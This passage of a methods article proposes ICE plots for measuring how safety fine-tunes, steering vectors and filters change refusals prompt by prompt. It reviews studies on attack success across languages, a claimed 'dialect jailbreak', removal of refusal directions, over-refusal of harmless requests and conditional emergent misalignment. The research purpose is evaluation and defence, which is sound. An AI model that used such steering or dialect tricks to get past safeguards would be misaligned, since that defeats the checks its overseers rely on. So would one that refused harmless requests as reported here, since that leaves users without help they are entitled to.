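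This distinction doesn't matter for some decisions. A doctor choosing between therapy and paroxetine needs to know only which patients do better on which, and a marker is as useful as a cause as long as the link holds among future patients. The distinction matters when someone plans to change x, or when the link between the marker and the cause may not hold in a new population. To learn whether x itself changes the effect, the experimenter has to set x. If the trial had also randomly assigned half the patients in each treatment group to an exercise class, any difference in paroxetine's effect between those patients and the rest, beyond chance, would be due to the class. Zhao and Hastie treat the plots as a source of causal hypotheses and say they should not replace a randomised experiment.

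### An estimate for people like this one

An individual curve does not estimate one person's own effect. It estimates the conditional average effect for people with the same recorded features:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x, c_i].

Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, stress that individual effects can also vary in ways those features don't explain. Suppose ten patients have identical records, and paroxetine, relative to therapy, would lower the scores of five by 6 points and raise the scores of the other five by 6. The conditional average effect is zero, and a perfect model would produce the same flat line for all ten. Data from more patients would not help, because the two groups cannot be distinguished from their records.

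Even the conditional average is hard to estimate from one trial. Miratrix and colleagues tested 18 methods on simulated experiments of 1,000 to 5,000 people, modelled on two real experiments in education. They assumed the best case, in which recorded features explain all the variation in effects. The most accurate method was BART with the treatment as one of its inputs, which is also how Goldstein and colleagues modelled the depression trial. In 97% of the scenarios, it was more accurate than assuming that everyone has the average effect. Yet the squared correlation between its predicted effects and the true ones averaged only 0.41. The rank correlation was 0.55. At a rank correlation of about 0.5, only 55–65% of the people a method places in the most responsive fifth belong there.

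How the model handled the treatment also made a large difference. When Miratrix and colleagues fitted separate BART models to the treated and untreated groups and subtracted one model's predictions from the other's, the two models' errors added up. The resulting estimates were on average less accurate than assuming the same effect for everyone.

The depression trial had 37 features and 156 patients, far fewer patients than the smallest of these experiments. In the analysis by DeRubeis and colleagues, predictions missed patients' final scores by 4.9 points on average, while the predicted advantage of one treatment over the other averaged 4.2 points. Nobody can check the predicted advantage for an individual patient, because each patient received only one treatment. There is fairly good evidence that treatment effects differ between groups of patients, but a single line on the plot is weak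 evidence about the patient it represents.

### When the evaluator runs both versions

An evaluator who runs every base prompt both with and without a safety intervention avoids several of these difficulties. This design guarantees unconfoundedness and overlap in z. The evaluator observes both outcomes for each prompt and does not need a fitted model to predict a missing one, so the errors in BART's predictions for the infants cannot arise. Two prompts with the same language, topic and severity can also show opposite effects.

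The evaluator needs the conditional average again to predict the effect on prompts outside the test set. A prediction for a new prompt has to come from prompts with similar recorded features, and it can fail in the same way as the predictions for the ten patients.

The assumptions about x remain as well. If the evaluator sorts existing prompts into French and English ones and compares the effects, language is a marker like marital status, since people who write in French may also ask about different things. Translating each prompt instead lets the evaluator set the language directly. The practical counterpart of the back-door condition is then that the translation must leave the rest of the prompt, c_i, unchanged. If the translator also makes the request more polite, the effect curve cannot separate the influence of language from that of politeness.

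## How could the plots be drawn for a safety fine-tune or a guardrail?

No published study appears to have drawn ICE curves for a safety intervention on a language model, but the parts exist separately. Evaluators run the same prompts with and without an intervention, interpretability researchers vary an intervention's strength, and several datasets rank prompts by the severity of the harm they request. The designs below are proposals for combining these parts, and nobody has yet shown how well they work in practice.

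The closest precedent is work on steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to change its behaviour in a chosen way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a target behaviour, such as willingness to accept correction. They multiplied the vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the target answer at each value. Each question therefore has its own curve, which shows how that preference changes with the intervention's strength.

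Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to each curve and plotted the spread of the slopes, rather than drawing all the curves together. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half the slopes were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those prompts. They also did the equivalent of colouring the curves, and found that in some datasets much of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No". Later work found the same problem on other data. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at the usual strengths.

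A slope summarizes a curve compactly but loses its shape. A preference that rises and then falls back can have a slope of zero, just like one that never changes. Choosing between two printed answers is also very different from refusing or answering a dangerous request in free text.

### The intervention on the horizontal axis

The simplest design puts the intervention on the horizontal axis, as Goldstein and colleagues did with the two depression treatments. Each base prompt is then a straight line from its refusal rate without the intervention (z = 0) to its rate with it (z = 1). Harmful and harmless prompts need separate panels, because a rising line is an improvement only for harmful prompts.

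If the intervention is an added instruction, the evaluator must decide what z = 0 means. Deleting the instruction removes its content, but it also shortens the input and may leave the model with no standing instruction. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which studies messages between AI agents, handles a similar problem with a placebo. One condition hides the message, and another replaces it with an uninformative message in the same format. An evaluator could likewise compare the safety instruction with a neutral one of similar length. Comparing it with no instruction measures the full effect of adding it, while comparing it with the neutral one isolates the effect of its content.

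The axis can have more than two positions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gave AI agents standing instructions that encouraged tool use, were neutral, or reinforced safety. Across these conditions, GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use ranged from 16% to 73%, and Claude's from 74% to 95%. The study plots one line per model. An ICE version would plot one line per task, and could show whether GPT-5.2's 57-point range came from a moderate change on most tasks or a complete reversal on some.

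### Strength on the horizontal axis

Many interventions can also be applied in part. Call a model's original weights θ₀ and its weights after a safety fine-tune θ₁. Then

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

is the original model at α = 0, the fine-tuned model at α = 1, and a mixture in between. Computing the mixture takes only arithmetic, with no further training.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) scaled a weight update in a similar way in *C-ΔΘ*. They trained two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and one to comply, and allowed fewer than 5% of the weights to change. They then multiplied the difference between the copies by α and added it to the original model. For each model and category of harm, they tried values of α from 0.1 to 3, looking for the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts within a cap on over-refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful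 prompts rose from 42.2% to 83.6% for crime and from 12.2% to 51.4% for health, while over-refusal rose from 1.2% to 2.6% for crime and from 1.2% to 10.8% for health. Each category had its own update and its own α, so these figures don't show how one fixed intervention affects different prompts. An ICE plot would require using the same update for every prompt and plotting each prompt's refusal rate against the same values of α.

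Such a plot would show how much of the intervention it takes to change the model's response to each prompt. Suppose the refusal rate for two harmful prompts rises from 10% at α = 0 to 90% at α = 1, but most of the increase comes before α = 0.2 for one and after α = 0.8 for the other. An on/off plot would show the same line for both. If later training partly undoes the update, refusals may drop first on the prompt that needed nearly all of it, though an evaluator would have to test that separately.

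The horizontal axis can also be steering strength. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models along 11 different refusal directions and plotted refusals against strength. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, almost regardless of the direction used. The test set had 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and the unsteered model refused half of each kind, so refusals could rise or fall in both. But Joad and colleagues plotted only averages, and a smooth average can come from harmless prompts that all gradually become more likely to be refused, or from prompts that switch abruptly at different strengths. In the second case, a developer could look at which prompts switch first.

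Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, added a harmfulness direction at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They averaged the refusal curves within groups of languages and found that languages with little text on the web needed more strength to reach peak refusal. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so each prompt had one answer at each strength. A curve for an individual prompt could therefore only jump between 0 and 1, which would show where the model switches between answering and refusing but not how close it was to switching. Sampling several answers at each strength would give a refusal rate instead.

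For a filter, the natural axis is its blocking threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. If the filter scores only the request, each prompt's curve is a single step, because the filter blocks the prompt at every threshold up to its score and at none above. If it scores the answers, the curve is the share of sampled answers that score at or above the threshold, which can fall gradually as the threshold rises. The evaluator can score all the answers once and then compute the curve for any threshold without running the model or the filter again.

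Very high strengths can make both the model's answers and their grades unreliable. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* found that a multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the model's preference, but often made its text incoherent or off-topic. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a grader based on phrases such as "I cannot" agreed with an independent judge on 78.1% of answers overall, but on only 50% at the highest strength, where the text broke down into repetition. A curve that falls at its right-hand end may therefore mean that the model has stopped producing readable refusals rather than started to help. An evaluator could count incoherent answers as a separate outcome and end the axis where they become common.

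### A prompt feature on the horizontal axis

The remaining design uses dos Santos and Lopes's effect curve, which is the difference between the outcomes with and without the intervention at each value of x. Here x is a feature of the prompt, and each base prompt has its own curve.

Severity is a good feature to start with, because the desired effect depends on it. A well-targeted intervention adds no refusals for harmless requests and many for dangerous ones, unless the model already refuses the dangerous ones. Severity scales already exist. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, label prompts Safe, Low, Medium or High in each of four categories of harm. Ding and colleagues use five tiers (Benign, Low, Moderate, High and Extreme), based on factors such as how clear the harmful intent is and how far the harm would reach.

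These levels have an order but no fixed distances. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) ties its scale for medical answers to written examples, with "stop your insulin" at 5 and suggesting a saline rinse at 1, but does not add severities together because the numbers only rank them. Spacing the levels equally on a plot is therefore a convention, and a steep segment between Moderate and High may only mean that the scale's designers put those levels far apart. Readers can rely on a curve's height at each level and on whether it rises or falls, but not on its slope. Neighbouring levels can also be hard to tell apart. A language model's draft labels matched the human ones for only 69.9% of the prompts that Ding and colleagues collected.

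The outcome could also be the severity of the answer instead of refusal. Hu and colleagues labelled 1,250 prompts and their answers on the same severity scale, and found that 89.3% of harmful prompts drew an answer less severe than the prompt. With this outcome, an answer that leaves out the worst details counts as less severe even if it isn't a refusal. But the severity of answers is hard to grade automatically. A GPT-5 grader scored 0.745 for prompts and only 0.356 for answers, on a measure from 0 to 1 that weights all severity levels equally. For now, automatic graders look more useful for placing prompts on the axis than for rating answers.

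### Collecting the data

For severity, the whole procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose the base prompts, and record features such as topic, language and length for later colouring. Variants of one scenario are not separate cases. *PRISM* (2026), which tests interventions on the activations of tool-using models, has 800 responses in each main condition, but they come from 40 scenarios in 19 families, and its error estimates resample whole families.
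2. Write a version of each base prompt at every level of severity.
3. Run every version with and without the intervention, in a new conversation each time and with identical settings, and sample several answers.
4. Have one grader label all the answers without knowing which condition produced them.
5. At each level, subtract the refusal rate at z = 0 from the rate at z = 1, and join the differences into one effect curve per base prompt.
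6. Draw the curves as they are, then draw a second plot with them centred at the lowest level.
7. Colour the curves by the recorded features, one at a time.

Writing the versions is the hardest step. For a request about locks, the Benign version could ask how a pin lock works, and the Low version how to open one's own front door after losing the key. The Moderate version could ask how to do it without leaving marks, and the High version how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed. The Extreme version could add a plan to attack the person inside. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark about chatbots and older people, used a language model to turn unsafe prompts into safe ones by removing the risky element and keeping the topic and structure. Three researchers then checked the results. A five-level scale needs the same kind of edit in smaller steps, and people who don't know the intended level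 should label each version. Even a careful edit changes more than severity, because any change to a prompt's meaning also changes its wording, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out.

With 200 base prompts, 5 severity levels, 2 conditions and 20 answers per combination, the severity design needs 40,000 answers. The other designs need more or fewer, depending on how many points each curve has.

| Design, with 200 base prompts and 20 answers per point | Answers needed |
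|---|---|
| Intervention off and on, one version of each prompt | 8,000 |
| 13 strengths including zero, one version of each prompt | 52,000 |
| Five severity levels, intervention off and on | 40,000 |
| Five severity levels at each of 13 strengths | 260,000 |

A filter that only blocks answers takes less sampling to test. The evaluator can sample 20,000 answers from the unfiltered model and apply the filter to those same answers to get the second condition. Such a filter can add refusals but never remove them, so none of its effect curves can go below zero. This does not work for a filter that sends flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic's biology filter does. The evaluator then has to sample the other model's answers too, and that model may answer some requests that the original would have refused.

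Grading 40,000 answers by hand would take about 1,600 hours at the rate of Ding and colleagues' annotators, who labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch. They corrected a language model's draft labels at about 90 an hour, which would cut the total to about 440 hours. They were judging the category and severity of a harm, and judging refusal is probably quicker, but most evaluators would still use an automatic grader and check a sample by hand. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and its grades matched people's on 92.5% of 600 answers. Searching for set phrases takes less computing but misses more. The phrase-matching grader in *Look Before You Steer* was right about nearly every answer it labelled a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals.

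An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities could avoid most of the sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the probability that an answer begins "I can't". That measure accounts for about 88% of the refusals in its labelled data. A randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing two versions of a model this way adds a risk, because if a fine-tune teaches the model to begin its refusals with "I'm sorry" instead of "I can't", the measure will fall even though the model refuses just as often. Sampling full answers is safer when the intervention may change how the model words its refusals.

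### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests a safety fine-tune on 200 base prompts, 100 about computer security (group A) and 100 about medicines (group B). The rates below are invented, and each is an average over one group.

| Invented data | Benign | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal rate, z = 0 | 2% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| A: refusal rate, z = 1 | 2% | 5% | 30% | 70% | 95% |
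| A: effect (points) | 0 | 0 | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| B: refusal rate, z = 0 | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| B: refusal rate, z = 1 | 35% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| B: effect (points) | +30 | +30 | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| Average effect, all 200 prompts | +15 | +15 | +15 | +20 | +20 |

On computer security, the fine-tune works as intended. It doesn't affect harmless questions, and it adds 40 points where the danger is greatest. On medicines, it makes the model refuse an extra 30% of harmless questions and adds nothing at the Extreme level. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude, about both groups, that the fine-tune makes the model somewhat more cautious about everything and slightly more so about serious requests.

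A subgroup test comparing the two topics without the severity axis would not have revealed the problem, because the effect averaged over the five levels is almost the same in group A (+16 points) and group B (+18 points).

The ICE plot would show 200 thin lines. With 20 answers per condition, each plotted value can easily be off by 16 percentage points, so individual lines would be ragged. But if the evaluator coloured the lines by topic, those for computer security would mostly rise from left to right and those for medicines would mostly fall.

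On the plain plot, height is the number of refusals added, so the over-refusal in group B is visible because its lines start around +30. Centring at Benign subtracts each line's starting value. Group A's average stays at 0, 0, +10, +30, +40 because it started at zero, while group B's becomes 0, 0, −10, −20, −30. This makes the contrast in direction easy to see, even if the medicine prompts started at very different heights. But it also hides the over-refusal, and a reader could take the −30 at Extreme to mean that the fine-tune makes the model more willing to answer the most dangerous questions about medicines, when it has no effect on them. The plain plot should therefore come first. Centring also spreads noise, because a chance error in the Benign estimate shifts every other point on that line.

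Even the plain effect curve shows only how much the fine-tune changed the refusal rate, not the rate itself, so the evaluator should keep the two ordinary ICE curves, for z = 0 and z = 1, beside the effect curves. Group B's effect of zero at Extreme is harmless because the model already refused 98% of those requests. If it had refused only 10% of them both before and after the fine-tune, the effect curve would look the same, but the model would be dangerous.

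### Percentage points or log-odds

The effects so far are in percentage points, but an evaluator can also measure them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of refusal. An intervention that adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing every prompt multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect in percentage points depends on how likely the model was to refuse each prompt before the intervention.

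| Refusal rate, z = 0 | Refusal rate, z = 1 | Effect in log-odds | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | +1 | +7.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | +1 | +20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +1 | +23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | +1 | +11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | +1 | +3.1 |

If these five rows were the five severity levels of one base prompt, its effect curve would be flat in log-odds and hump-shaped in percentage points. A reader of the curve in points might think the intervention targets requests of middling severity, when it shifts the log-odds equally at every level and that shift changes the rate most in the middle. Effects can also look equal in points but differ in log-odds. Two prompts that both gain 3 points have parallel lines on an on/off plot in points, but if one goes from 50% to 53% and the other from 95% to 98%, the second gains about eight times as much in log-odds.

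In the invented example, group B's effects at Moderate and High are +20 and +10 percentage points, but both multiply the odds of refusal by 2.25, so the drop between those two levels disappears in log-odds. The groups' opposite trends remain, with the effect falling from about 2.3 at Benign to zero at Extreme in group B and rising from zero to about 2.7 in group A. An evaluator who finds opposite trends on both scales can be fairly confident that they don't come from the choice of scale.

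Percentage points show how an intervention will affect users. If a service receives 10,000 harmless medical questions a day, an effect of +30 points means it refuses 3,000 more of them. Points can also be averaged across prompts, since the mean of the prompts' refusal rates is the refusal rate for the whole set. This doesn't work with log-odds. Two prompts with refusal rates of 50% and 98% have an average rate of 74%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 87.5%.

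Log-odds are better than probabilities for testing whether an intervention acts more strongly on some prompts than on others, regardless of how much room each prompt's probability had to change. Tan and colleagues similarly measured the model's preference between two answers as the difference in their raw scores, which equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. They expected this difference to respond more linearly to steering than a probability would.

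Log-odds also matter for rare and severe failures, such as those at the Extreme level of a severity axis, because a plot in percentage points can make an important improvement look negligible. Raising refusals from 98% to 99.9% adds only 1.9 points but cuts the number of harmful answers by a factor of 20. If someone can send the same request 100 times, with an independent chance of success each time, their probability of getting at least one harmful answer is 87% at the lower refusal rate and about 10% at the higher one.

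Log-odds are hardest to measure where they are most useful. If all 20 sampled answers are refusals, the estimated log-odds are infinite. The usual fix is to add half an answer to the counts of refusals and non-refusals, but 19 and 20 refusals then still differ by 1.15 in log-odds, which is more than the whole effect in the last table. Twenty answers cannot distinguish a refusal rate of 98% from one of 99.9%. To tell such rates apart, an evaluator has to draw thousands of answers at the Extreme level, but can partly make up for this by drawing fewer at the middle levels.

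## For which kinds of prompts have safety interventions been found to work differently?

Most published evidence consists of averages for groups of prompts, not curves for single prompts. Some researchers ran the same prompts before and after an intervention, so the change within each group measures the intervention's effect. Others compared groups on only one version of a model. A gap between those groups may have existed before any safety training, so it doesn't show that an intervention affected them differently.

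### Languages before and after safety training

Neuwinger and colleagues varied the intervention. They took chat models that already had some safety training and fine-tuned them on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. To test the models, they built harmful prompts and matching harmless ones in 60 languages from 200 original requests. They measured harm by attack success, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer.

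| Model, before → after training | Attack success, English | Attack success, all languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% → 0.2% | 15.9% → 2.0% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3% → 0.3% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

The training barely changed Olmo's behavior in English, but in Swahili it cut attack success from 20.3% to 1.0% and raised over-refusal from 0.3% to 45.1%. Testing only in English would have missed both changes.

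In a few languages, the training had the opposite of its usual effect. Attack success against Olmo fell in 58 of the 59 languages other than English, but in Amharic it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The same training cut attack success against Apertus in Amharic from 31.8% to 1.3%. Apertus's over-refusal fell in most languages but rose from zero to 27.3% in Yoruba.

The two reversals are weak evidence because they may be based on very few answers. In both sets of results, at least one language has fewer than 30 answers that the grader could score. Six unsafe answers out of 26 would give 23.1%, and three refusals out of 11 would give 27.3%. The evidence for Olmo's rise in over-refusal is much stronger, since the rise appears in dozens of languages.

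It made little difference whether a language was in the training data. The success rate of attacks on Olmo fell from 24.3% to 2.8% in the languages it was trained on, and from 15.1% to 3.3% in 16 languages it wasn't trained on. Amharic and Yoruba were both in the training data, so missing examples can't explain their odd results.

These figures are averages over requests. Since most requests exist in many languages, an evaluator could draw one effect curve per request, with languages along the horizontal axis, to see whether the same requests stay dangerous in every language or whether the dangerous requests differ by language. Another comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues suggests that averages could easily hide such a difference. Keeping the models fixed, they replaced generic terms in translated prompts with local ones, such as the name of a real group or institution. The two versions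 drew unsafe answers about equally often, but of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one version, only 40–45% did so in both.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, also varied the intervention. They started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that had almost no safety behaviour left because other developers had removed the direction in their activations that produces refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO on different sets of languages to teach the models to refuse again, then tested each version on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table shows attack success for the larger model.

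| Language of the prompts | Refusals removed | After training in English only | After training in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

English-only training reduced unsafe answers in every language, but the model still answered about one in five Slovenian prompts unsafely. Whether the training helped more in German or Slovenian depends on the scale. The rate of unsafe answers fell slightly more in Slovenian (53.5 percentage points) than in German (48.4), because the German rate was lower to begin with. But the odds of an unsafe answer fell about 70-fold in German and only 11-fold in Slovenian.

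The 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so its advantage could come from the amount of data. The choice of languages probably matters too, because training on six widely used languages, with six times as many examples as English alone, still left attack success at 11.1% in Slovenian.

For the smaller model, by contrast, English-only training led to a lower average attack success rate (2.5%) than training in all 12 languages (3.5%), although Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the balanced set as the best for both sizes. English-only training also made the smaller model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be no use to a Slovak speaker. The test prompts were all harmful, so these attack rates don't measure over-refusal.

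### A side effect of harmless fine-tuning

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how fine-tuning a model for reasons unrelated to safety affects its safety. The fine-tune is not a safety intervention, so any change in refusals is a side effect. The design is otherwise the same as a before-and-after test of an intervention, with z = 1 standing for the harmless fine-tune.

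They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families several times in each language, and evaluated 357 models in all. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests, posed in English and in the language of the fine-tune, and measured the compliance rate, which is the share of those requests that the model goes along with.

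The direction of the change depended on the model, the language of the fine-tune and the language of the test. Gemma-3-1B originally complied with 30.2% of the harmful English requests. It complied with 65.5% after fine-tuning on harmless English examples, and with 76.8% after fine-tuning on a Hindi translation of the same examples. The larger Gemma-3-4B complied with about as many harmful English requests after English fine-tuning as before, but after Portuguese fine-tuning it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests.

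Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi raised its compliance with English requests from 34.5% to 50.5% but lowered its compliance with Hindi requests from 23.0% to 13.7%. With a gentler training setting, compliance with Hindi requests instead rose slightly, to 25.3%. How the effect of fine-tuning differs between languages can therefore depend on how strongly the developer trains the model.

Lower compliance doesn't always mean a model is safer. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with English requests fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after Hindi fine-tuning, but fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B models also complied less with harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this model, the smallest in the study, was simply getting worse at answering.

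Hawkins and colleagues also give results for a few single prompts. On one, Llama-3.2-1B refused in all three runs after English fine-tuning and complied in all three after Chinese fine-tuning. They chose these examples to illustrate large differences, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are. Curves for all 440 requests would show whether the rise from 30.2% to 65.5% in Gemma-3-1B came from the model becoming somewhat more likely to comply with every request, or from it switching from refusal to compliance on about a third of them.

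### How much steering each language needs

The language gap is already large in unmodified models. Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Across three chat models, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in the top tier, 78.9% in the middle tier and 43.9% in the lowest. This part of the study compares language groups without changing the models, so the gap could reflect safety training that carried over poorly from English or a weaker grasp of the languages in general.

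Their steering experiment, in which lower tiers needed more strength to reach peak refusal, varies the intervention. Its plot shows Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate for harmful prompts in each tier against the strength λ. For a tier g with N_g prompts, the height of its curve is

PD_g(λ) = (1/N_g) Σ f(λ, c_i), summed over the prompts in tier g.

This is Friedman's partial dependence formula, with strength as the varied feature and the average taken over only one group. The plot shows three partial dependence curves, one per tier. Each curve is the average of ICE curves that Aziz and colleagues did not draw.

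To see why lower tiers need more strength, take a prompt's harmfulness score s, which measures how far its activations point along the harmfulness direction v. Since v has length 1, adding λv raises the score by exactly λ. If the model refused whenever the score passed a threshold t, the strength needed for a refusal would be

λ = t − s.

Harmful prompts in low-tier languages have lower scores on average, so they need a stronger intervention to reach the threshold. Harmless prompts in these languages also score lower, and in most languages the scores still separate the two kinds well, so the low scores don't mean that the model fails to recognize harm. A developer who chose one strength from English prompts would therefore tend to make the intervention too weak for low-tier languages.

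However, a single threshold does not explain every prompt. Aziz and colleagues also built a version that adds the direction when a small classifier judges the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise. For 52.1% of the harmful Amharic prompts, the classifier correctly judged the prompt harmful and the method added the direction, but Qwen still did not refuse. An ICE curve for each of these prompts would show whether Qwen starts refusing at a greater strength or never does.

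Individual curves would also make the tier averages easier to interpret. The averages fall after their peaks, so some prompts must switch from refused back to answered as strength increases. A tier's average therefore doesn't give the share of prompts that have switched to refusal by each strength, as it would if every prompt switched only once. The average also can't show which prompts switch back, or whether new and lost refusals cancel out near the peak.

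Refusal rates can differ widely between languages in the same tier. Without steering, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 43.5% in Yoruba, both in the lowest tier. Qwen also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts, so the higher rate in Yoruba doesn't necessarily mean it was better at recognizing harmful prompts.

The version with a classifier also helped some models and hurt another. Aziz and colleagues score it by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. With a classifier trained only on top-tier languages, average selectivity in the lowest tier rose from 15.3 to 38.6 points in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5. Llama's drop seems to have come mainly from where the classifier drew the line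 between harmful and harmless prompts, which a few examples from the target language could correct.

### Who seems to be asking

The evidence on users' identity is weaker, because the main studies compare groups of users without changing the model. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They ran more than 225,000 conversations, each opening with a short biography of an invented user followed by a sensitive request.

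GPT-3.5 refused requests for right-leaning political arguments 44% of the time for conservative personas and 76% for liberal ones. For left-leaning requests, it refused conservative personas 68% of the time and liberal ones 40%. The model was thus more likely to refuse users who asked for arguments against their own side. Averaging over the two types of request hides this pattern, because the refusal rates are then 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals.

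For requests for forbidden information, such as how to cheat on a test, a persona's politics made no significant difference to how often GPT-3.5 refused. It refused younger, female and Asian-American personas more often. Those results deserve some caution, because two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on this type of request. Li and colleagues had also kept only requests that the model refused for some trial personas and answered for others, so the gaps are probably larger than for ordinary sensitive requests. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the study is best read as an early demonstration that refusals can depend on who appears to be asking.

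In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two fixed models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some versions of the prompt included a one-line biography stating the user's race or nationality. Others had no biography, but the instruction was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

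Qwen refused no prompts. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, and Haq and Saldías count all of these as refusals. Only 38 were explicit refusals on policy grounds, and the rest were "soft" refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |
| AAVE, no biography | 116 |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
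| Singlish, no biography | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the low figures for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safeguards. Their control casts doubt on this for AAVE, because standard English without a biography drew slightly fewer soft refusals than AAVE did. The simplest reading is that the biography raised refusals and AAVE did not lower them. Singlish did draw fewer soft refusals than the control, but each dialect was tested in only one wording, and any rewording might cause a gap as large.

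It is also unclear how much of this concerns safety. A reply requesting the full prompt may be a response to an unfinished sentence, and Wikipedia openings are not dangerous requests. To learn whether safety training produced the gap, an evaluator would need to compare Gemma's responses to the same prompt versions before and after that training.

For 706 sentence openings in the study, the model completed the sentence for some profiles and refused for others. Plotting an individual curve for each opening across the profiles would show whether the gap comes from a small set of sensitive topics or from scattered changes on almost any topic.

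### Prompts that resemble the training data

An intervention can work on ordinary prompts but leave the problem in place in a particular context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow type of bad example behaves badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues varied three interventions meant to reduce emergent misalignment.

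The first dilutes the bad examples with good ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. They also tested it with a standing instruction to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. With that instruction, 25.0% of answers were misaligned when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, and 22.3% were still misaligned when only 20% was.

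The cue can also be non-technical. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which contained both fish and a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

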